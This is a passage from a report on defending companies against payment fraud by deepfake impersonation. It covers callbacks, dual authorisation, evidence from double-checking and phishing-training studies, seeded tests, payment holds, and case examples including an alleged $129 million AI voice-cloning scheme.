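The hardest failure to prevent is when the person with authority over the money honestly believes the deception. In 2025, fraudsters imitating the voice of Italy's defence minister asked the businessman Massimo Moratti to help pay a ransom for kidnapped journalists, who did not exist. He made two transfers of just over €470,000 each to a Dutch account, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*. If his bank had called to check, he would have confirmed both. The authorities later recovered the money. A bank can ask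 who requested such a payment and encourage the customer to contact that person independently, but it may not be able to contact them itself.

Each failure can leave a sign in the records, if the company keeps enough detail.

| Failure | Sign in the records |
|---|---|
| The attacker supplied the number | The number dialled appears in the request but not in the older supplier file |
| The attacker changed the contact details beforehand | The phone number on file changed in the weeks before a request for new bank details |
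| The attacker diverted the call | Someone switched on call forwarding shortly before, or the real person has no record of the call |
| Secrecy or urgency stopped the call | Waivers and missing entries are most common for senior people's requests, or the payment left unusually fast |
| The principal was honest but deceived | The log names someone who was passing on another person's request, and no further call follows |

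Most of these signs are easy to find after a loss, but they are more useful if the software looks for them before releasing a payment. For instance, it can hold any change of bank details that follows a change of phone number within 60 days. Payment delays and account-name checks can help when the callback has gone wrong.

### The Ferrari attempt and personal questions

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition. They appeared to come from the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but the number was unfamiliar. Bloomberg reported that the executive then received a phone call from a voice that convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive became suspicious and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

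The approach was very similar to the one that later worked at Fideuram, but it failed when the executive asked a single question. It was a good question because the answer was recent, private and unlikely to appear online. But the executive asked it only after noticing something wrong, and a company cannot count on the next employee to notice and respond as cleverly.

If staff always asked a personal question, they would not need to be suspicious first, but the check would still be weaker than a callback. An attacker who has read someone's messages may know the answer, and a genuine chief executive may have forgotten it. A wrong answer is therefore a good reason to stop, but a right one should not be enough to release a payment. Personal questions work best alongside a callback, particularly when an attacker might have diverted the call. A code phrase agreed in person serves the same purpose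 and is harder to guess, as long as people do not store it in their email.

### Insurance conditions

Some insurance policies that cover impersonation fraud pay only if the company verified the request before sending money. If an employee skips the callback and the request is fraudulent, the insurer may refuse to cover the loss.

Even if a company completes the call, its insurance policy may not cover the kind of loss it suffers. Apache recovered part of its money and claimed about $2.4 million from its insurer, Great American, under a computer fraud clause. In 2016, a US federal appeals court ruled for the insurer. It reasoned that the loss did not result directly from the use of a computer, because the email was only one part of a scheme that also involved phone calls and Apache's own decision to pay. The ruling depended on the clause's wording and did not set a standard for callbacks.

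Before buying a policy, a company should ask the insurer which requests need a call, where staff must get the phone number, what record it will accept as proof and whether an authorised waiver affects the cover. It should then compare the answers with what its staff do in practice. A strict procedure may look good on an insurance application, but if the insurer makes it a condition of cover, any skipped call could give the insurer a reason to reject a claim.

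### Calling every time or only when suspicious

Suppose a company faces 100 payment fraud attempts. Under one policy, staff call back only when they are suspicious, which happens in 40 cases. Under the other, they must always call, but they skip 15 of the calls. Under both, they carry out 90 per cent of the calls they make correctly, and a correct call always stops the fraud. These rates are illustrative.

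| | Call when suspicious | Call every time |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 40 | 85 |
| Frauds stopped | 36 | 76.5 |
| Frauds that get through | 64 | 23.5 |

The mandatory call stops about twice as many frauds, even though staff often break the rule. The gap would widen as fakes improved. If better voices and stories halved the number of cases that seemed suspicious, calling only when suspicious would stop only 18 frauds, while the mandatory call would still stop about 76.

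Under the mandatory policy, 15 frauds still get through because nobody called and 8.5 because someone called incorrectly. Raising the share of calls made from 85 to 95 per cent would stop another nine. Making every call correctly, while still skipping 15, would stop another 8.5, so the two improvements are about equally useful in this example.

The example overstates the benefit of the mandatory call by assuming that a correct call always works. Suppose that 10 per cent of the attempts reach the company through an honest but deceived executive, and that callers accept the executive's confirmation. The call would then stop about 69 frauds instead of 76. Callers would catch most of the additional missed frauds if they also asked where the request began.

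A company should replace the 85 per cent with a rate from its own records, but an overall rate can mislead. Suppose nine requests in ten are routine and the rest are urgent requests from executives. If staff call back on 95 per cent of the routine requests and 50 per cent of the urgent ones, the overall rate is 90.5 per cent. But if every attacker poses as an executive in a hurry, the company will stop only 45 frauds in 100, not many more than if staff called only when suspicious. The company should therefore watch the rate for urgent requests from senior people most closely.

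## Setting up dual authorisation

Staff are most tempted to skip a callback when a senior person is in a hurry. Dual authorisation requires a second person to approve the payment, which gives the company another chance to stop it. How well this works depends mostly on whether the second person decides independently.

### How it works

Most business banking software can enforce dual authorisation by holding a payment that one employee enters until another logs in separately and approves it. The same rule should cover new payees, changes of bank details, payment limits and the list of approvers. Otherwise, someone who controls one login could add an invented colleague and approve the payment under that name. An internal form with two signatures is much weaker, because an employee with full payment rights can send the money without it.

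Dual authorisation works well against a stolen password. The thief can enter a payment, but it won't go through unless a colleague approves a transfer that nobody in the office has mentioned. A deceived employee is harder to guard against because they can explain the payment to the colleague and sincerely vouch for it. At Fideuram, the chairman and the head of finance were both involved in the transfers, and neither stopped them.

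### What a second approver adds

Suppose two approvers each miss 30 per cent of frauds. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, 9 per cent of frauds (0.3 × 0.3) will get past both.

Now suppose that the second approver simply follows the first in some share of cases, f, and judges independently in the rest. If each approver's own miss rate is m, then

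share of frauds that both miss = m × (f + (1 − f) × m)

With m at 0.3 and f at 0.8, this comes to 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 26 per cent. Most of the benefit is gone, although the records still show two approvals for every payment.

| Arrangement | Frauds missed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One approver | 30 |
| Two independent approvers | 9 |
| Second follows the first half the time | 19.5 |
| Second follows the first 80% of the time | 26 |
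| The same, but each relaxes and now misses 40% | 35 |

In the last row, two approvers do worse than one careful person working alone.

Two approvers can make the same mistakes even if they never copy each other. Suppose half the frauds are crude and each approver misses 5 per cent of them, while the other half are polished and each approver misses 55 per cent. Each approver misses 30 per cent overall, but about 15 per cent of all frauds get past both, not the 9 per cent found by multiplying their overall miss rates. Among the polished frauds, about 30 per cent get past both.

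Adding a second approver also increases false alarms, since either person can stop a payment. If each wrongly stops 10 per cent of genuine requests, two people deciding independently will stop 19 per cent. The pair is still better at telling fraud from genuine requests, with a d' of 2.22 against 1.81 for one person. If the second approver follows the first 80 per cent of the time, the pair's d' is only 1.83.

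### Experiments with pairs

Approving payments that software has already screened has much in common with supervising automation. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people supervising automation alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to report, and just as likely to follow its wrong directions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow bad advice, but no less likely to miss something when no warning came.

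In the 1999 experiment, individuals missed 41 per cent of the events that the computer aid failed to report. Two people who missed events at that rate independently would both miss only 17 per cent, so a crew that does no better than one person loses a large benefit. Crew members share a task and can talk about it, so the result for crews applies most directly to approvers who look at a payment together.

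One likely reason is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own. Latané and colleagues gave it that name in 1979, after finding that people clapped and shouted less loudly in groups than alone. *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, reports an experiment on whether social loafing affects monitoring. Thirty-six people did three tasks in a simulated chemical plant, including cross-checking a highly reliable automated process. The researchers told one group that they alone were responsible for the cross-checking and the other group that a crewmate was checking the process too.

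Another experiment, with 46 people and a similar task, added a third group, who also expected a crewmate but knew they would receive individual feedback on their performance. People who expected a crewmate but no individual feedback cross-checked significantly less than either of the other groups and were more likely to miss a surprise failure. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, also examined loafing and individual feedback in two experiments.

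Loafing has to be severe before it cancels the benefit of a second approver. If one careful approver misses 30 per cent of frauds, two independent approvers will still do better as long as each misses less than about 55 per cent (the square root of 0.3). Copying is the greater danger because it removes the independence that this calculation assumes.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals provide the best evidence from real work, because many of them require two nurses to check certain medicines. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. They distinguished independent checks from primed ones, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other, for example by saying "This is 5 millilitres, isn't it?"

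Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses.

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses almost always followed the double-checking rule but hardly ever checked independently. Where the rule applied, double-checking had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The data are compatible with anything from a useful reduction in errors to a modest increase. With only 36 independent checks, the study provides almost no evidence of how well independent checking works.

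Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses where a double-check was optional. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for these doses, and the errors were less serious. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check has a particular worry and tells the colleague what to look at. But the researchers did not assign the checks at random, and nurses who ask for one may simply be more careful.

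Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and judged three to be of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often staff followed the rule. Across the review, staff followed it for 52 to 97 per cent of doses. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that checking by two people works better than checking by one.

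Some studies are more favourable to double-checking. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The error rate was 29 per cent lower, but avoiding each error took about 1,160 extra checks, and the researchers doubted that the reduction mattered clinically. An audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, linked double-checking to lower odds that an error would be harmful. It compared errors with one another, so it cannot show how many the checks prevented.

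A record of a double-check also shows little about what the second person did. In a hospital simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30 per cent completed any other item. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists the main obstacles as including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check was unnecessary. Payments staff could face the same obstacles.

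Medication errors are accidents, but a fraudster can prepare a story for the second approver of a payment too, so the hospital studies may overstate how well a primed check would work against deception. Australian Pharmacist's *Double-checking does not always reduce medication errors* reports that Westbrook still advised pharmacists to follow recommendations for independent double-checking until better evidence was available. That seems sensible for payments too, provided the checks really are independent.

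### Whether the time is well spent

Westbrook and colleagues found that a double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, even though nearly all the checks were primed. At that pace, a company with 20,000 payment requests a year would spend about 2,130 hours on second approvals, which would cost about $128,000 at the $15 per quarter-hour used earlier.

Suppose four of the requests are fraudulent, each would cost the company $500,000, and one approver misses 30 per cent of them. An independent second approver would prevent average losses of about $420,000 a year, well above the cost of the arrangement, even with another $27,000 for false alarms. A second approver who follows the first 80 per cent of the time would prevent only about $84,000, less than the arrangement would cost.

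The company could instead require two approvals only for the riskiest 1,000 requests, such as those with a new payee or changed bank details. The checks would then take 107 hours and cost about $6,400. If those requests included all four frauds, even the weak second approver would be worth the cost.

### How redundancy can reduce safety

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that posting more guards at a nuclear site could make it less secure. Engineers call such backups redundancy and often estimate their benefit by multiplying failure rates, as in the calculation that gave 9 per cent. Sagan gave three reasons why this method can mislead.

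Backups can fail from a common cause. In 1989, debris from an exploding tail engine disabled all three hydraulic systems on a United Airlines DC-10. Similarly, two approvers who rely on the same forged invoice can both be deceived by it. Each added approver is also another person who might commit fraud and another login that could be stolen.

Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of stealing any one employee's login. If only two people can approve payments, the chance of stealing both logins is 0.04 per cent. If any two of ten people can approve them, the chance of stealing at least two logins is about 1.6 per cent. That is still far below the 18 per cent chance of stealing at least one of the ten, so dual authorisation helps either way. But a company should have only as many approvers as it needs to cover absences.

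Sagan's second reason was shirking, which is much the same as social loafing. His third was overcompensation, in which people take larger risks because they believe a backup protects them. For instance, a company might drop its callbacks or let junior staff release larger sums because two people now sign.

Sagan showed that redundancy can backfire, but not that it usually does. A second approver cannot release a payment that the first has refused, so the danger is that other people become less careful. A company should therefore keep its other controls when it introduces dual authorisation, and check that the first approver's error rate does not rise.

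### Keeping the two decisions separate

The second approver should be someone who took no part in the request and does not report to the person who made it. They should also have had no contact with the supposed executive or lawyer. The payment software can assign each request to someone on the approved list, so that a deceived employee cannot pick the colleague most likely to approve it.

The second approver then needs evidence that did not come through the first employee. They should at least see the original request, the supplier's older record and the log of any callback. A summary that begins "Confirmed with the finance director" may lead them to skip the rest. Better still, they can make the callback themselves, following the procedure in the previous section, to learn something the first employee didn't know.

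The first decision can't be hidden from the second approver if requests reach that person only after a colleague has approved them. The software could instead send each risky request to both people at once and release the money only if both approve. This takes some extra time, because the second person also reviews requests that the first would have stopped. EU law requires two people to separately verify certain identifications made by AI, as a later section explains.

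Approvers need to be able to refuse a superior as much as they need good evidence. A refusal should automatically hold the payment and go to someone outside the chain of command, such as the head of internal audit. The approver should not have to prove fraud or first explain the refusal to the executive who requested the payment. Senior managers should say in advance that they will support an employee who holds up a genuine payment, and then do so.

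The company can check how often each approver refuses requests. If an approver has handled 1,000 requests without refusing any, their true refusal rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, someone who relied on noticing signs of fraud, with the d' of 1.81 from the earlier example, would catch only about 17 per cent of frauds. An approver who compares account details with an independent record could refuse just as rarely and still catch far more, so the company should find out how the approver checks requests before judging their refusal rate.

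Individual feedback may also reduce loafing, as it seems to have done in the experiment with 46 people. Approvers should know that the company records their decisions under their names, and they should hear later about any fraud they approved or stopped.

### The $129 million indictment

On 5 November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit over the $129 million fraud mentioned earlier. No court has convicted any of the three on these charges. They were arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom, and extradition requests are pending, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). Although the title mentions "Super Intelligence", the alleged fraud used AI to imitate voices and faces. Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges, according to Heaton (2026), in *A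 fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*.

The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and targeted thousands of companies, often through their accounting departments. An employee would receive an email that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential deal. The employee would then have a phone or video call with an AI imitation of the executive. The false executive referred the employee to another member of the group, who impersonated a lawyer at a major firm and said where to send the money.

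Prosecutors say that Soall kept a handwritten script called "Lawyer Call" to persuade employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*). According to *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, Brinsa's (2026) commentary on the indictment, employees who asked whether anyone else had signed a confidentiality agreement were to be told "not yet".

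In one alleged attack in October 2024, an employee at a New York investment firm, which Brinsa describes as a bank, authorised a transfer of $2.85 million. The firm's operations department stopped the payment at the last moment, according to Edelson (2026) in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*. In another alleged attack, a Rhode Island bank lost $2,684,580, according to the indictment cited in ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). Brinsa dates that loss to about a month later.

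The New York case may not be a success for dual authorisation. The employee believed the story and the back office stopped the payment, but Brinsa notes that the indictment doesn't explain why the back office stepped in. Staff there may have followed a rule, called the real chief executive, or noticed something odd about the receiving account. The published accounts also don't describe the Rhode Island bank's checks, so a second person may have approved that payment too.

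The indictment also cannot show how often a second check works. ABC News lists six losses that add up to about $32 million, a quarter of the alleged total, but nobody has published how many attempts failed or who stopped them.

The script suggests that the fraudsters wanted to keep the employee from involving a colleague. A mandatory second approval brings one in without asking the employee to break a promise of secrecy. An attacker who expects this can approach both people, each with a message that seems to confirm the other's, as reportedly happened at Fideuram. The second approver then needs evidence from outside the conversation as much as the first does.

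### Choice Escrow and the cost of declining

A company that turns down dual authorisation may also lose its claim against the bank. BancorpSouth offered dual authorisation, which it called dual control, to its customer Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company that handled money for property sales. Choice Escrow declined it in writing.

In November 2009, after a warning about fraudulent transfers abroad, Choice Escrow asked whether the bank could block foreign payments. The bank said it could not and again recommended dual control. Choice Escrow declined a second time because it often had only one suitable person in the office. In March 2010, criminals used an employee's stolen login to send $440,000 from the company's account to a bank in Cyprus.

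Choice Escrow sued to recover the money, and in 2014 a US federal appeals court ruled for BancorpSouth. Under the law governing such transfers, a bank normally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment, but it can shift that loss to the customer by following a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A customer can also bear the loss if it refused a reasonable procedure and agreed in writing to be bound by payments made under a different one. The court found that dual control was reasonable for Choice Escrow, despite its small staff, and also allowed the bank to pursue its legal costs.

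The Choice Escrow ruling concerned a thief who used a stolen login, the kind of attack that dual authorisation handles best. If an employee with authority to pay is deceived into sending the money, the same law usually treats the payment as authorised, and the company normally bears the loss whatever security procedure it chose. A small company can avoid Choice Escrow's staffing problem by naming an approver who works elsewhere, such as an owner or an outside accountant, but some payments will then have to wait until that person is free.

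## Training and testing employees

Callbacks and second approvals work only if staff carry them out, so most organisations train their employees and test them with simulated attacks. The best evidence on whether this works concerns phishing emails. In the usual method, embedded training, the employer sends a fake phishing email, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the mistake.

### Large trials of phishing training

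Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, ran a 15-month trial at a company with more than 56,000 employees. They sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen staff. Half of them saw a training page if they fell for an email, and the other half did not.

| | No training page | Training page |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 3,087 | 3,593 |
| Entered a password or ran a harmful attachment | 2,155 | 2,730 |

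The group with the training page made 27 per cent more of the serious mistakes. Since the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the page itself probably did some harm. It may have done so by reassuring people. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered the page, 43 per cent said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent thought it meant the company was protecting them from bad emails. However, only 151 people completed the questionnaire. Reading the page was also optional, so the trial does not show how well compulsory training would have worked.

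A simpler measure, a short warning banner on the fake emails, worked much better. Staff who received the banner clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times in a group of similar size without it. The banner appeared only on the fake emails, so it may work less well once people also see it on genuine ones.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of a California hospital system over eight months in 2023. When employees fell for a simulated phishing email, four groups saw different kinds of training page and a control group saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's rate of about 14 per cent. How recently people had taken the compulsory annual security course made no significant difference.

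The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 per cent of recipients, while one about holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8 per cent. A company that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June could see its click rate fall by 29 percentage points even if nobody had learned anything. A falling click rate is therefore weak evidence that training works unless the company compares trained staff with untrained staff who receive the same emails.

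The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the training. Over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of failing a later test than those who left it unfinished. Ho and colleagues think people may have learned something from the exercise, because finishing an ordinary page of advice had no such benefit. But fewer people finished the interactive exercises, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

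### Reminders and repeat mistakes

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the effect of training content from the effect of a reminder. They sent three fake phishing emails in six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. In one group, employees who fell for an email saw a training page. In another, they received an email, copied to their manager, which warned that a second failure would mean compulsory training but gave no advice on spotting phishing. The table covers people who fell for at least one email and still had a chance to improve.

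| After the first mistake | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning worked about as well as the training page, so the benefit probably came from the reminder. In interviews with 25 employees, most said they had closed the page without reading it, and the few who had read it already knew the advice. Compulsory training for people who failed twice made no significant difference, and neither did offering a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email.

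Reminders may wear off quickly. Training appeared to help in the six-week study, where the emails came a few weeks apart, but not in the 15-month trial, where they were more widely spaced. The researchers suggest that this spacing could explain the difference. If they are right, short, frequent reminders would be a better use of time than a longer course.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 phishing tests that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff who clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not clicked. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for them, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

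Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the data cannot show whether the page did harm or just failed to help. The estimated effect was larger when the next email used the same kinds of persuasion, such as urgency or authority, which is the opposite of what good training should achieve. The effect almost disappeared after pages that combined an appeal to emotion, or a simple rule of thumb, with a clear request to report suspicious emails. That design is promising, but each page came with a particular email, so differences between the emails may explain the result.

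### Training against cloned voices and fake video

Controlled tests of training against deepfakes are scarcer, and most use pictures of faces. For cloned voices, *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) found that hearing examples of fake speech improved listeners' detection only slightly. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) likewise reports modest gains from teaching people which cues to listen for.

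*Fooling the Mind Twice* reports an experiment in which 110 people judged whether 40 video clips were real or fake, learned the right answer after each one, and then judged the same clips again. Accuracy rose from 63 to 68 per cent with one set of videos and from 60 to 68 per cent with another. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, and participants could have remembered some of the answers. Even with that advantage, they accepted about 39 per cent of the fakes as real. They also overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

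*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* describes a randomised trial of 184 people in which a short training session raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the control group. Trained people caught more fakes but became worse at recognising real faces, so part of the effect may have been greater suspicion. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), neither practising on ten images with feedback nor being told how AI makes images improved detection.

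Training works better when it matches the tool that made the fake. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, trained 524 people to spot AI-made faces from one of five image generators. Some learned that generator's typical flaws, and others received general training covering all five. With GPT-5 images shown one at a time, accuracy rose from 82 to 94 per cent after the specific training but stayed at about 75 per cent after the general training. For another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, general training lowered accuracy from 88 to 81 per cent. The 342 people who returned five months later had not become significantly worse.

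This shows that people can learn and remember the flaws of a particular tool. But a company does not know which tool a criminal will use, and the next version may not have the same flaws. Training staff in what to protect should stay useful for longer. In the phone experiment described earlier, clear warnings about which information to protect cut disclosures by more than half.

### How staff can expose an attack together

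The best argument for relying on alert employees is that only one of them has to raise the alarm. In the 15-month trial, the company added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. Staff reported about 9 per cent of the fake emails. Around a tenth of those reports came within five minutes, and 30 to 40 per cent came within half an hour. The reporting rate held steady throughout the trial.

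Employees also reported real attacks. Lain and colleagues searched for messages similar to those reported in the last five months of the study and identified 252 phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. About two-thirds of all reports were correct. Software sorted most of them, leaving the IT department only about one and a half reports a day to judge by hand.

If each person who receives an attack has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of n people reports it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The table also shows the chance that at least one person clicks if each has a 12 per cent chance of clicking, about the average rate among trained staff in the hospital trial.

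| People who receive the attack | At least one reports it | At least one clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 5 | 41% | 47% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 99.8% |

If a phishing email reaches 50 employees, it is almost certain that someone will report it and that someone will click. Reporting therefore helps only if the security team acts quickly on the first report, for example by removing the email from other inboxes. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attack reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and that at least one report would arrive in the first five minutes "with high probability". That is a little optimistic, because if a tenth of reports come that quickly, the chance of getting one in five minutes is between 55 and 92 per cent, although it rises above 90 per cent within half an hour.

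The calculation also assumes that every attack will look suspicious to some people. If clumsy and convincing attacks are equally common, and 20 per cent of recipients report the clumsy ones but nobody reports the convincing ones, the average reporting rate is still 10 per cent. But the chance that 50 recipients expose an attack falls to about half.

When a cloned voice phones a single clerk, only the first row of the table applies. The Arup and Fideuram frauds were of this kind, aimed at one or two people. A company can still benefit a little from having many employees if it asks them to report failed attempts too, since an attacker who fails with one employee may try another.

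Companies and banks could also share reports with one another. The alleged $129 million scheme targeted thousands of companies, so a warning from one could have helped the next. Linking cases can also help recover money. The FBI's recovery of the Oregon city's money depended on an earlier case involving the same bank account.

### Seeded tests at airports

A seeded test is a known fake placed in real work to measure whether staff catch it. Airports have used such tests for years because real bombs and guns rarely appear in baggage. Their software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the images of between 1 and 4 per cent of bags. The screener presses a button when something looks suspicious and learns immediately whether the threat was a test.

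In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more of the false images were also more likely to catch the real items. An earlier comparison by other researchers found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another, so the link may depend on the quality of the images.

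The airport study does not show whether seeded tests make screeners better at their job, because every screener saw false images and there was no comparison group. The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from the laboratory work by Becker and colleagues described earlier, in which added targets helped people find rare targets that resembled them. Eye tracking suggests the benefit was narrow because people looked more towards items resembling the added targets but did not inspect more items overall.

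Tests can be unrealistic even at airports. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate a sample of the false threat images used to test them, and the screeners found that a sizeable minority looked artificial. A screener who recognises a test by its flaws may score well and still miss a real weapon.

### How to read a test result

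If a payments team catches 27 of 30 seeded fakes (90 per cent), the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 73 to 98 per cent. The team may miss very few such fakes or about a quarter of them. If it catches 24 of 30 three months later, the drop could easily be due to chance. Even a score of 30 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of 88 per cent. The company would need about 140 seeded fakes to estimate a rate near 90 per cent to within 5 percentage points.

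An overall detection score can hide a serious weakness. For example, if a team tested with 30 simulated attacks catches all 27 emails with a slightly wrong supplier address but misses all three calls in a cloned voice, it still scores 90 per cent. A company should therefore report results separately for each kind of attack, and treat its team's ability to detect untested kinds as unknown. It should also count false alarms.

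Judging individuals takes many more tests. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needed about 100 seeded images for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person. A standard formula predicts how reliability grows with the length of a test:

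r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the present reliability and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. If a test of 100 images has a reliability of 0.7, a screener would need about 171 images to reach 0.8 and 386 to reach 0.9. If four clerks shared 20,000 payment requests a year and each needed as many tests as a screener, about one request in 14 would have to be fake to reach 0.9 within a year. Most companies can therefore use seeded tests to judge a team or a procedure, but not to rank the team's members.

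For payments, the most useful measure is whether staff followed the procedure. The company can send a false request to change a supplier's bank details and check whether anyone rang the number on file before approving it. Some requests should appear to come from a senior person in a hurry, because that is when staff are most likely to skip the call. The payment system must block every test request at the last step, so that no money is sent if staff approve one.

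### What testing costs

Tests can give people false confidence. One employee interviewed after the six-week study had fallen for two of the three fake emails but said of phishing at work, "I've never received a real one". Another thought the training page was a security feature that had stopped a real attack. People who believe every suspicious message is a test may also see little harm in failing.

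Some employees resent the tests, though perhaps fewer than managers fear. Most employees interviewed after the six-week study approved of the tests, while a minority were annoyed or objected to the extra work. But only 25 of the roughly 200 people invited had volunteered, and their company had run such tests for years.

Tests that imitate senior managers can cause more trouble. The company in the 15-month trial planned another fake email, imitating a fraud in the chief executive's name, but cancelled it after it confused staff. A company testing this kind of attack should get the executive's agreement and have someone ready to answer questions.

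Testers also try to stop colleagues from warning one another. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) spread participants across 30 random groups partly for this reason. This helps measure each person's own response, but in a real attack a company wants colleagues to warn each other. Outside a research study, a company should therefore allow warnings during tests and count them as successes.

Blaming people for failed tests is probably the most damaging mistake. Some good employees will fail by chance. If the pass mark is 26 out of 30, a clerk who catches 90 per cent of fakes in the long run will still fail about one test in six. Punishment also gives people a reason to hide real mistakes, and a quick admission may be the only way to recover the money. Even in the 15-month trial, only 6 per cent of the people who fell for a fake email and saw no training page reported it straight away. The hospital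 system assured staff that their results would not affect their employment, which is a sensible rule for any company.

In their 2024 paper, Lain and colleagues suggest replacing some surprise tests with announced drills, much as fire drills became scheduled exercises. The email would say it is a test and ask the employee to report it. A payments team could rehearse a callback the same way, with a colleague playing an impatient chief executive while the clerk finds the number on file, makes the call and holds the payment. None of these trials tested such drills. A company would also still need occasional surprise tests, because a drill cannot show what staff do without warning. But the callback drill would give staff practice in refusing a senior person, which they do not get from reading a page about suspicious links.

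## Choosing controls that work when nobody is suspicious

Even well-trained staff will sometimes believe a good fake, so a company also needs controls that work whatever the employee believes. A mandatory callback is one such control, provided staff make the call. Payment and login systems can provide others that are harder to skip.

Stopping a payment is much better than trying to recover the money later. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade body, shows that in 2025 victims got back only 20 per cent of the money they lost to fake chief executives, and 48 per cent of what they lost to false invoices and changed bank details. British banks must now reimburse many victims, but the duty covers only individuals, very small businesses and small charities, up to £85,000 a claim.

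### Holds on payments to new accounts

A hold makes the payment system wait for a set period, such as one working day, before it sends money to an account the company has never paid, including a new account for an existing supplier. Because the hold applies to every new account, an attacker cannot avoid it with a more convincing voice or story.

A hold helps only if somebody uses the time to check the payment, ideally a colleague who makes the callback. A warning can also come from outside the company. According to Williams, a Portuguese bank raised the alarm in the Fideuram fraud two days after the first €4.98 million left. If Fideuram had waited those two days before sending the other €90 million to new accounts, the warning might have come in time to save most of the money.

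Banks can hold payments too, but a company shouldn't count on it because, unlike the company's own hold, a bank's requires suspicion. Since October 2024, UK law has let a bank delay a payment by up to 72 hours beyond the normal deadline, but only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

There is little evidence on how well holds work. In Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), a study for the UK payments regulator, eight payment firms reported introducing holds or pauses for high-risk payments since 2023. Fraud covered by the reimbursement rules fell by an estimated £73 million a year, but the firms had changed many other things, so the study cannot show how much the holds contributed. Losses on international payments, which the rules do not cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Some of that increase may have come from fraudsters switching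 to international payments to avoid the new controls.

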